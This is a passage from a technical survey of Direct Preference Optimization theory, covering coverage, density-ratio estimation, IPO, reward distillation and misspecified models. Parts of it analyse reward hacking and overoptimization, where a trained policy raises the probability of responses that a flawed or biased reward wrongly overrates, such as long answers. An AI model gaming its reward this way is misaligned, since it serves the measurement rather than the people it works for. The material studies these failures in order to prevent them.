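With the standard settings in the first row, the methods are tied within the margin of error. χPO is much less sensitive to long training and small $\beta$. Part of this advantage comes from stronger regularization, since at the same $\beta$ the χPO policy stays much closer to the reference model. The experiment supports χPO as protection against bad settings, but gives little evidence about whether it can produce a better model than well-tuned DPO.

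### Unknown sources and fresh samples

The chi-squared penalty measures distance from the reference model, which makes sense only if that model also wrote the pairs. Often it didn't. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method called PEPO for this situation. It works in three steps:

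1. Split the preference pairs into a few separate subsets.
2. Train one policy on each subset with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. Small add-on sets of weights keep this cheap.
3. Give each response its lowest probability under any of the policies, after an adjustment that puts them on a common scale, and rescale so that the total is 1.

Taking the minimum of the policies' probabilities changes little where the data are plentiful, because the policies should agree there. They extrapolate differently to responses missing from the data, and such a response keeps a high probability only if every policy gives it one. If three policies give an unseen response probabilities of 0.4, 0.02 and 0.001, the minimum is 0.001. The minimum can't remove an error that all the policies share, which is a real possibility when they start from the same model.

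Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee without assuming anything about who wrote the responses. It covers only the tabular case, in which every response has its own free parameter, and the number of pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. With $10^{470}$ possible texts, the guarantee is of no practical use for language models. They consider extending it to general policy classes the main open problem.

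The experimental results are better than this suggests. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, using each method's best epoch. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a version of PEPO that needs less compute and takes the minimum token by token won 76.1%, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an added supervised loss. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The drawback is that every policy in the ensemble has to run whenever the model generates text.

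A more direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the trained policy's own responses. Huang and colleagues note that such online methods reduce overoptimization, though new feedback is expensive. They help because the more a policy overrates a response, the sooner that response appears in its samples, where the error can be found. Developers sampling from the reference model would see the response with a reference probability of $e^{-20}$ about once in every 485 million responses. If they sample from the policy that gives it 1%, they see it about once in every 100, and a judge can then mark it down.

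Even without new labels, developers can use on-policy samples to estimate the KL penalty. In the example where the pairs compare only A with B, adding a very small KL penalty to the DPO loss would break the tie between policies with equal loss and give C a probability of 0.22, close to its reference probability of 0.20. The penalty excludes the most extreme policies, but it would still be small for a policy that gives a 1% probability to a response that is very rare under the reference model.

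### What missing data predict about reward hacking

If missing responses cause overoptimization, quality should fall faster when $\beta$ is small, because the same overestimate of an unseen response's reward then raises that response's probability much more.

The KL divergence should rise as quality falls, but the decline should not begin at the same KL value in every case, because the same KL divergence can occur with very different coverage.

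Held-out preference pairs should give little warning that a policy is producing bad text missing from the training data. They usually come from the same source as the training pairs and lack the same responses, so the policy can rank them well and still produce such text. A few comparisons of the policy's own responses should therefore help more than many additional pairs from that source.

The theory doesn't predict which unseen responses will gain probability. That depends on the network, as with "No" and "Never", and the coverage coefficient doesn't favor long answers over short ones.

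Good coverage also doesn't protect against a biased judge. In the earlier example of a judge with a slight, unjustified preference for long answers, the optimal DPO policy at $\beta = 0.1$ wrote long answers 98% of the time. That policy has a coverage coefficient of only 1.9, which is very safe by this measure. The pairs contain plenty of long answers, and more pairs from the same judge would only make the estimate of the bias more precise.

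## Ratios between distributions that barely overlap

Samples from two distributions may not be enough to estimate their density ratio if the distributions differ greatly, because a finite sample from one may contain nothing that resembles the samples from the other. A classifier can then separate the two sets almost perfectly even though its estimate of the ratio is wrong by many orders of magnitude. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. DPO mostly avoids it when trained on ordinary preference pairs, even though preference training can move a policy many nats from its reference model. The problem does arise when one response almost always beats the other, or when the chosen and rejected responses come from different models.

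### An accurate classifier with a wrong ratio

In their simplest example, Rhodes and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from each of two bell curves centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of a millionth and the other with a standard deviation of 1. They then fitted a logistic classifier with a single free parameter, which sets how fast the log ratio falls as the distance from zero grows. The estimated ratio was far off. Neither the model class nor the optimizer caused the error, because the model can represent the true ratio exactly and a grid search finds the minimum of the loss.

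In a rough calculation, the samples from the narrow curve all lie within about 4 millionths of zero, while the nearest sample from the broad curve is usually about 100 millionths away. A classifier can switch from "narrow" to "broad" anywhere between those distances and still label every sample correctly. The correct switching point is about 5 millionths. If the classifier switches at 50 millionths instead, its log ratio at 10 millionths is about +13 when the true value is −36, and the error goes undetected because there are no samples at that distance.

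Rhodes and colleagues found that the problem appears when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. In another of their tests, each correlated pair of Gaussian variables added about half a nat, and a single classifier became severely inaccurate beyond 20 nats, or roughly 40 pairs. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. The KL divergence of the narrow bell curve from the broad one is just 13.3 nats, yet 10,000 samples were too few.

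### How many samples a ratio needs

The KL divergence is an average log ratio, so at a typical sample from the first distribution, the second has a density lower by a factor of about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. It takes roughly that many draws from the second to get a sample nearby, or about 600,000 draws at 13.3 nats and 485 million at 20 nats. This argument is only a heuristic, but it fits Rhodes and colleagues' observation that exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly. They also cite a theorem by McAllester and Stratos that estimates of the KL divergence based on density ratios need a sample size exponential in the number of nats.

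*Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) proves bounds on the error in the ratio itself, for smooth estimators with early stopping. The lower bound on the root-mean-square error contains the factor $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which grows about 148-fold as the KL divergence rises from 2 to 12 nats. The bound on the average absolute error has no such factor. In experiments on five-dimensional data at 1 to 14 nats, the root-mean-square error rose steeply with the KL divergence, while the average absolute error rose mildly.

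This is less of a problem for DPO because the implicit reward uses the logarithm of the ratio. If an estimate of the ratio is 10% too high everywhere, its logarithm is off by about 0.1 everywhere, but the estimate itself is off by 0.2 where the ratio is 2 and by 200,000 where the ratio is 2 million. Kitazawa's lower bound grows with the KL divergence because the ratio's values also grow with it.

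Even with unlimited data, the ratio can be hard to learn. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, studied two bell curves of equal width whose centres are a distance $R$ apart. Training starts at a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, and the lowest possible loss is about $e^{-R^2/8}$, which equals $e^{-\mathrm{KL}/4}$. The loss is so flat around that minimum that ordinary gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to get close. Liu and colleagues prove that rescaling every gradient to length 1 solves this for the bell curves. For a wider family of distributions, their guarantee also requires replacing the logistic loss with an exponential one.

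A better optimizer can't remove every difficulty. In *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023) constructed data with many independent coordinates, each slightly different in shape from a normal distribution, and used normal noise with the same mean and covariance. By a standard measure, the data and noise overlap by 99% in one coordinate. These overlaps multiply, so with 1,000 coordinates the overlap is about 0.007%. The squared error of the best estimate still shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, but it grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A language model's response consists of many tokens, so long responses might cause the same problem.

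Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) show in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* that the best noise distribution is not the data distribution itself, even though overlap matters. To estimate the variance of a bell curve from equal numbers of data and noise points, the best bell-shaped noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. When noise points far outnumber data points, the ideal noise favors places where the data density is most sensitive to the unknown parameter. Chehab and colleagues also find that the best share of noise points is generally not one half. In DPO, developers can choose which responses to compare, but they can't adjust the noise distribution or its share separately, because the noise is always the mirror image of the data and there is always the same amount of each.

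### Why most preference pairs overlap

DPO doesn't learn to tell the policy's responses from the reference model's. It learns to tell each pair from its mirror image, which contains the same two texts. If the two rewards differ by $d$, the better response comes first with probability $\sigma(d)$ in the original pairs and $\sigma(-d)$ in the mirror images. The log ratio between the two is $d$ when the better response comes first and $-d$ when it comes second, so the KL divergence is

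$$d\,\sigma(d) - d\,\sigma(-d) = d\tanh(d/2)$$

The table shows this divergence for several gaps, along with two consequences. The fourth column gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate the gap to a fixed precision, relative to the number needed when the two responses are equally good. The last column gives the increase in average loss when the model's margin is twice the true gap.

| Reward gap | Better response wins | KL divergence in nats | Comparisons needed | Extra loss if the margin is doubled |
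|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.52 | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.93 | 38 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 10.0 | 5,500 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 20.0 | 121 million | 0.00000004 |

Response length doesn't affect the divergence between a pair of responses and its mirror image. The divergence is the same for two 1,000-token essays as for two one-word answers with the same reward gap. Even if a judge picks the better response 99% of the time, the divergence is only 4.5 nats, so noisy labels keep DPO far below the threshold of 20.

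When the gap is 10, an error of 10 in the implicit reward hardly changes the loss, though the ranking can still be good. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a model whose loss is within 0.0004 of the minimum loses at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy in predicting which response wins. They give no such guarantee for the size of the log ratio.

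The policy can still move far from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 2 becomes a difference of 20 nats between the two responses' log ratios, although the KL divergence between the two classes in the classification problem stays at 1.52 nats. Any error in the estimated gap is also multiplied by 10. The policy may also produce responses unlike any in the pairs, where the estimate is an extrapolation.

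All of this assumes that the label depends only on the rewards. If the chosen response always comes from a model $P$ and the rejected one from a model $Q$, the divergence between the pairs and their mirror images is $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which grows with length. If each term adds 0.05 nats per token, the total for 300-token responses is 30 nats. The pairs for Limite 1B are like this, with a large model as $P$ and a small one as $Q$. A single habit of the large model might be enough to distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one in nearly all the pairs. The loss would then be close to zero, and the pairs would add little further information about whether the answers were right.

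### Rewards that grow without bound

Suppose judges always prefer $a$ to $b$. The pair with $b$ chosen never occurs, so the KL divergence from the mirror image is infinite. Wills and colleagues show that the margin with the lowest loss is the log-odds of the preference, which is also infinite here. Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, based their criticism of DPO on this case. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) restate the criticism in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, where they say that the optimal policy must give $b$ zero probability for any finite $\beta$.

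*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the general training objective from which Azar and colleagues derived IPO. The policy maximizes the average of $\Psi(p)$ minus a KL penalty, where $p$ is the probability that its response beats a comparison response and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as DPO's. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% then increases $\Psi$ by 2.3, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. When the win rate is close to 100%, a tiny gain can therefore outweigh a large KL penalty. IPO uses the win rate itself as $\Psi$, so the same two improvements increase it by 0.009 and 0.4.

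IPO gives each pair a finite target for the difference in log ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) writes the loss as the squared distance between that difference and the target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5 nats. If $a$ wins only 60% of repeated comparisons with $b$, the target is +5 for the wins and −5 for the losses, which averages to 1 nat.

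Few real preferences are deterministic, but most datasets make them look that way because they contain one label per pair. A pair on which judges would split 60–40 appears with a single winner. At $\beta = 0.1$, the correct difference in log ratios for this pair is 4.1 nats, but reducing its loss to 0.01 requires a difference of 46. Fisch and colleagues prove that if no response appears in more than one pair and each has its own parameter, DPO pushes the difference to infinity for every pair. A larger $\beta$ can slow this but can't prevent it. In a real network, shared parameters and limited training keep the differences finite.

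IPO's fixed target has its own drawback, because extra evidence that one response is better than another can shrink the distance between them. Suppose $y_3$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_1$, and the target is 5 nats for each pair. IPO then places $y_3$ 10 nats above $y_1$. If the data also include a direct win of $y_3$ over $y_1$, the distance shrinks to 6.7 nats under Fisch and colleagues' formula.

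### Distilling a reward model

*Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) sums up Azar and colleagues' diagnosis as a combination of two causes, the unbounded $\Psi$ and the lack of an explicit reward model. Fisch and colleagues address the second. They train a reward model on the preference pairs first, then fit the policy's implicit reward to its scores by minimizing

$$\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

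This method, called reward distillation, gives every pair a finite target because the reward model's scores are finite. The pairs need no labels at this stage, so developers can use as many as they like. The reward model can also be larger than the policy. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimizes the loss is the optimal policy for that reward model under the usual KL penalty.

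They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using one reward model as the true judge, which scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time. When it won half the time or less, so that the training data favored short summaries more than the judge did, every form of distillation earned significantly more reward than DPO and IPO. The best form in these cases used five reward models trained on data with different length preferences. On each example, the policy could follow whichever model fitted it most closely, often one with the opposite bias to the training data. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

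Distillation improved little on DPO when there was no artificial bias. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, the policy distilled from one reward model beat the initial model in 65.6% of comparisons, while DPO beat it in 64.2%. The difference would probably be larger if unbounded rewards did great damage in ordinary training. Choosing checkpoints on validation data, as Fisch and colleagues did for the summaries, may already stop DPO before the damage occurs.

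A finite target also doesn't correct a biased judge. With the judge from the earlier example, who slightly prefers long answers, distilling a perfectly trained reward model leads to the same optimal policy as DPO.

### Telescoping estimation

Rhodes and colleagues' own remedy is to replace one large gap with several small ones. They insert intermediate distributions between $p_0$ and $p_m$ and use the identity

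$$\frac{p_0}{p_m} = \frac{p_0}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}}{p_m}$$

The method has three steps:

1. Mix samples from the two distributions in gradually changing proportions to make a dataset for each intermediate distribution. With discrete data, replace a few dimensions at a time.
2. Train a classifier to separate each dataset from the next one.
3. Add up the log ratios from all the classifiers.

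In the example with the narrow and broad bell curves, adding three intermediate curves, with widths evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, would leave neighbours only about 3 nats apart. In that experiment, telescoping with 100 samples gave a better estimate than a single classifier with 100,000. On images of handwritten digits, a single classifier barely improved on a Gaussian noise distribution, while telescoping improved on it by roughly 360 nats per image.

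Rhodes and colleagues don't explain in theory why the method needs so few samples. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) also describes a weakness in the method. Each classifier learns from two neighbouring distributions, but the final sum applies it to samples from the two ends of the chain. In a test with two well-separated bell curves and three intermediate distributions, every classifier was accurate on its training distribution but inaccurate at the ends, so the total was wrong. Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to tell all the distributions apart at once, so it learns from samples along the whole chain.

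### New reference models and fresh pairs

Preference training can form a similar chain. Developers can run DPO, make the result the new reference model and run DPO again. The log ratios from successive rounds then add up to the log ratio between the final policy and the original reference model. But each ideal round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling, so after $K$ rounds the policy is

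$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta}$$

A single round with the coefficient $\beta/K$ has the same optimum.

Changing the reference model therefore doesn't do what telescoping does. A pair and its mirror image are equally far apart under any reference model, and if the pairs stay the same, each round re-estimates the same reward gaps. Errors also accumulate, so with the judge who slightly prefers long answers, ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ favor long answers as strongly as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

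Fresh pairs can help because they change which responses are compared. If C's reward exceeds A's by 10, A beats C about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the gap is very hard to estimate. Suppose three responses of intermediate quality divide the gap into four steps of 2.5. Reward differences add up under the Bradley-Terry model, so we can estimate the whole gap by summing the estimates for the four steps. This takes about 97 times fewer comparisons in total than comparing A and C directly, for the same precision. The method telescopes through responses of increasing quality instead of through mixtures of samples.

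*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for online training. In earlier guarantees, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of rewards $R$, because a strong policy almost always beats a weak opponent and those wins provide little information. The paper's method, SE-POPO, starts with the reference model as the opponent, replaces it with the improved policy about $R$ times, and adds a bonus for exploring responses that might win. The number needed then grows as $R^7$, so doubling the range multiplies it by 128. The theorem assumes a Bradley-Terry judge and preference probabilities that are linear in known features.

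The reference model in the SE-POPO loss never changes. The proof therefore supports updating the source of the comparisons, but it gives no reason to update the reference model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent with ordinary iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the current policy wrote both responses, its win rate against the initial model rose from 87.0% after the second round to 91.2% after the third. When the initial model wrote one of the two, the win rate rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%, and the distribution of rewards barely changed. SE-POPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1% for iterative DPO.

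Fresh pairs may also help with the weakness that Srivastava and colleagues found in telescoping, since each round adds labels for responses that the current policy writes. This is an analogy, because their experiments concern classifiers trained on fixed distributions, and SE-POPO's guarantee doesn't depend on it.

### Agents with many turns

An agent acts over many turns, so the policy's density ratio to the reference model for a whole trajectory is also a long product, with one factor for each turn. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) proposes weighting these factors by raising each turn's ratio to a power, which is smaller if the reference model was confident in that turn and larger if it wasn't. The reasoning is that a failed trajectory usually contains many correct turns, and training should concentrate on the few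 where it went wrong.

The formula's factors are successive turns of one trajectory, so despite its resemblance to telescoping, it has no intermediate distributions to bridge the gap between the two being compared. The training data may also have the overlap problem in its severe form, because the chosen trajectories come from experts and the rejected ones from the model's own failures, so the divergence can grow with every turn. The derivation also assumes that the ideal policy takes each expert action with a probability close to 1, which is nearly the deterministic case.

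Zhao and colleagues report average rewards, on a scale of 0 to 100, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on household tasks (ALFWorld) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). The "unseen" tasks involve new objects or goals:

| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 70.7 | 83.6 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
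| DPO on trajectories | 75.0 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| Ratio estimation without turn weights | 75.0 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 63.9 |
| Ratio estimation with turn weights | 75.5 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 64.5 |

Most of the advantage over DPO remains without the turn weights. The weights add between 0.4 and 0.8 points, about as much as the results vary between runs. The full method also produced a smaller margin between chosen and rejected trajectories than DPO did, so its better scores did not depend on a larger margin.

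## When the model cannot represent the true reward

The problems described so far come from missing or insufficient preference data. DPO can also learn a bad policy when it has unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. This can happen when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of the network's parameters makes the implicit reward equal to the true one.

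### What a misspecified model converges to

The standard reference is White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. Suppose the data come from a distribution $g$, and the model can produce only the distributions $f_\theta$, none of which equals $g$. Lecture notes from Stanford University derive the main result in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g] - \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f_\theta)$$

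The left side is the average log-likelihood with unlimited data. Since the first term on the right doesn't depend on $\theta$, maximizing the likelihood means minimizing the KL divergence. The estimate therefore converges to the member of the model class with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution.

When a model predicts an outcome from an input, this divergence is an average over the inputs, so the most common inputs count most. For example, if a straight line is fitted by least squares to the curve $y = x^2$, its slope is +1 when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and −1 when they are spread evenly between −1 and 0. More data from either range only makes the estimate of that range's slope more precise. A quadratic model would recover the same curve from either range.

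In DPO the input is a pair of responses and the outcome is the judge's choice. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited labels DPO picks the implicit reward $\hat r$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(a)-r^*(a')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(a')\big)\Big)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of pairs that compare $a$ with $a'$, and each KL divergence is between two win probabilities. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the network can express, with the pair counts as weights.

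The set of implicit rewards a network can express has far fewer dimensions than the set of all rewards. A network with 8 billion parameters can vary its implicit rewards in at most 8 billion independent directions, and a single prompt has vastly more possible responses than that. This makes an exact match with the true reward unlikely, but it doesn't show how far the true reward is from the nearest one the network can express. Training practices such as early stopping and weight decay restrict the network further. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that the link between rewards and policies no longer strictly holds under such constraints.

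Most theory does not address the case where the model cannot represent the true reward. For example, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that the policy class contains the optimal policy. They call this assumption standard and note that even the derivation of the DPO loss needs it.

### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, here called Middle, Best and Worst, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, so its average reward is 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$ for Middle, $e^{-\theta}$ for Best and 1 for Worst. It can make Middle more likely than Worst only by making Best less likely than Worst by the same factor.

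Set $\beta = 1$. Each kind of pair then asks for a different value of $\theta$:

| Pair | True reward gap | Gap in the model | $\theta$ that fits | Count, first dataset | Count, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and Worst | 1 | $\theta$ | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Middle and Best | −1 | $2\theta$ | −0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Best and Worst | 2 | $-\theta$ | −2 | 5 | 10 |

DPO has to compromise between 1, −0.5 and −2, and the counts determine where it ends up:

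| Policy | $\theta$ | Middle | Best | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, counts 50, 5 and 5 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, counts 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

On the first dataset, DPO makes the best response the least likely of the three and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. IPO does the same to a smaller degree, with an average reward of 0.97. On the balanced dataset, DPO improves the policy. The sign of $\theta$ changes when pairs of Middle and Worst are about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds.

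A smaller $\beta$ magnifies the difference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy trained on the first dataset gives Middle 98% of the time and Best 0.03%, while the policy trained on the balanced dataset gives Best 99% of the time.

The first dataset's labels are sound. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, and the calculation uses exact win probabilities, so there is no sampling noise. Coverage is also good, since all three kinds of pair appear and no policy can have a coverage coefficient above 3. The earlier guarantee, that DPO finds a good policy when the data cover all policies, does not apply here because it also requires the policy class to contain the optimal policy, and this class does not.

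The unbalanced counts are somewhat artificial, because two independent draws from this reference model would produce the three kinds of pair equally often. But real datasets often contain responses from other models, so their mix of pairs can be far from what the reference model would produce.

### Why reinforcement learning gives a different answer

A reinforcement learning stage with the same one-parameter policy and the true reward would reach $\theta \approx -1$ at $\beta = 1$. That policy gives Best 66% of the time and has an average reward of 1.42, which is better than DPO achieves with either dataset.

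A calculation by Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explains the difference. They show that each gradient step on the RLHF objective is, up to a constant factor, also a step that reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y') - \hat r_\theta(y)+\hat r_\theta(y')\big)^2\Big]$$

with the sampling distribution held fixed during the step. Reinforcement learning therefore also fits differences in reward, but it weights each pair by how often the current policy would produce it. At $\theta = -1$, about two thirds of that weight is on Best and Worst, and only 9% on Middle and Worst. In the first dataset, Middle and Worst make up 83% of the pairs.

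The two methods nearly agree when the reference model generates both responses, the rewards differ little, and the policy stays close to its starting point. Both methods then use almost the same weights, and the logistic curve is almost straight. Real training rarely meets these conditions.

DPO can fail to improve a policy even when the pairs are balanced. Shi and colleagues use the same kind of policy with two good responses, each worth 1, and a bad one worth 0. The policy can suppress the bad response only by favoring one good response over the other. Because the pairs favor neither good response, DPO keeps the uniform policy at any $\beta$, with an average reward of 0.67. Reinforcement learning at $\beta = 0.1$ gives one of the good responses almost every time, which raises the average reward to nearly 1 but reduces variety. Gopalan and colleagues object that this example depends on a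 degenerate, symmetric reward, so they built an example where DPO makes the policy worse.

Training a reward model first works worse than DPO when the reward model is the weaker network. In a second version of the example, the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score the bad response halfway between the two good ones. The best fit then gives all three responses the same score, so reinforcement learning has no reward differences to optimize and returns the reference model. DPO recovers the optimal policy, whose average reward is 0.84 at $\beta = 1$.

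Shi and colleagues assume unlimited data and exact optimization in both stages, and their results depend on which network can represent what it needs to:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | The methods tie | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Reinforcement learning is at least as good | Either can win |

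In the bottom right case, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards. Labelling fresh samples during DPO training can then outperform both, but does not always close the gap when only the policy is too weak.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder task than the reward model, although DPO seems to have an advantage when the policy is much larger (175 billion parameters against 6 billion in one well-known case). The reward model scores a finished response, while the policy has to choose each token according to how well the reference model would probably continue from there, so it has to learn the reward and the reference model's behavior together.

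This can also make DPO need more data when both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ preference pairs, the squared error of a suitable reward model shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. They cite work in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough for an effective reward model. If 5% of 4,096 features mattered and the constants in the two bounds were equal, DPO would need about 2.4 times as many pairs.

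They also ran small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, reinforcement learning on the true reward did better than DPO with fresh samples. When they left the policy unrestricted and trained only the last layers of the reward model, DPO did better. DPO also did better when they restricted both.

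The theory depends heavily on exact optimization. In the film-review test described earlier, DPO earned more reward than PPO even when PPO had the true reward. According to the table, PPO should earn more when the policy is too weak, and the two should tie when it is strong enough. Difficulties in running reinforcement learning can more than offset its advantage in weighting.

### Auxiliary variables

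AuxDPO, the remedy proposed by Gopalan and colleagues, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, so it no longer distorts the policy. Developers discard the offsets after training.

Without a restriction, the offsets could explain all the preferences and leave the policy untrained. AuxDPO therefore requires

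$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big] = 0$$

where $\delta(y)$ is the offset of response $y$. An offset that satisfies this condition would not change the first step of reinforcement learning from the reference model if someone added it to the reward. In the example, the condition requires Middle and Best to have equal offsets. With the responses in the order Middle, Best, Worst, the true reward then splits in only one way:

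$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\,0.5,\,0) + (1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$$

The first part is the policy's implicit reward at $\theta = -0.5$, up to a constant, and the second consists of offsets. Together they fit every pair exactly, so the counts no longer matter. AuxDPO reaches an average reward of 1.20 on both datasets. This is below the 1.42 that reinforcement learning reaches, because AuxDPO's derivation relies on an approximation of the policy near the reference model that is accurate only for large $\beta$.

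On language models, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that they turned into preference pairs. They then measured how many MMLU-Pro questions each model answered correctly:

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

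These gains are large, but misspecification may not explain them. With 8 billion trainable parameters and a few responses in each batch, the gradients in the condition are almost certainly linearly independent, so the only exact solution is to set every offset to zero. The implementation instead penalizes violations of the condition and adds a second term to keep the offsets from shrinking to zero, so it is only loosely related to the method in the proof. It also reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

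If misspecification were the cause, AuxDPO's advantage over DPO should grow as the network becomes more restricted. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of trainable layers and report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights. But the results in the table come from full fine-tuning, where misspecification should be mildest.

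### Preferences that no reward explains

A larger network can reduce the errors described so far, but it can't help if the preferences themselves don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO can express preferences only as differences between scores, so for any three responses A, B and C, its log-odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A must sum to zero. Wills and colleagues compute the same sum for the actual preferences and average its square over random triples. They call this average the triangle-curl, and it is zero exactly when some reward explains all the preferences. In their bounds on DPO's loss, a larger network can make one error term as small as desired, but it doesn't change the term with the triangle-curl.

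Cyclic preferences violate the condition, and so do many preferences with a clear order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three responses, F, G and H. F beats G 60% of the time, F beats H 60% of the time, and G beats H 88% of the time, so majority preference ranks F first and H last. If all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit still gives G the highest score, about 1.11, compared with 0.98 for F and 0 for H. At $\beta = 0.1$, and with equal reference probabilities, a model trained with DPO would produce G more than three times as often as F.

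Xing suggests that limited attention produces such data. A judge may easily see why G is better than H but overlook what makes F better than both, for example when H contains a subtle error. The 60% then reflects how hard the difference is to notice, but a Bradley-Terry model fits it as a small difference in quality. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers, Xing found cyclic patterns larger than sampling noise would explain.

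In this case, the implicit reward is easiest to interpret when the policy is fully flexible and data is unlimited. If both responses in each pair are also drawn independently from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against that distribution. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies this ranking with the Borda count, a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the data, such as which annotator gave them.

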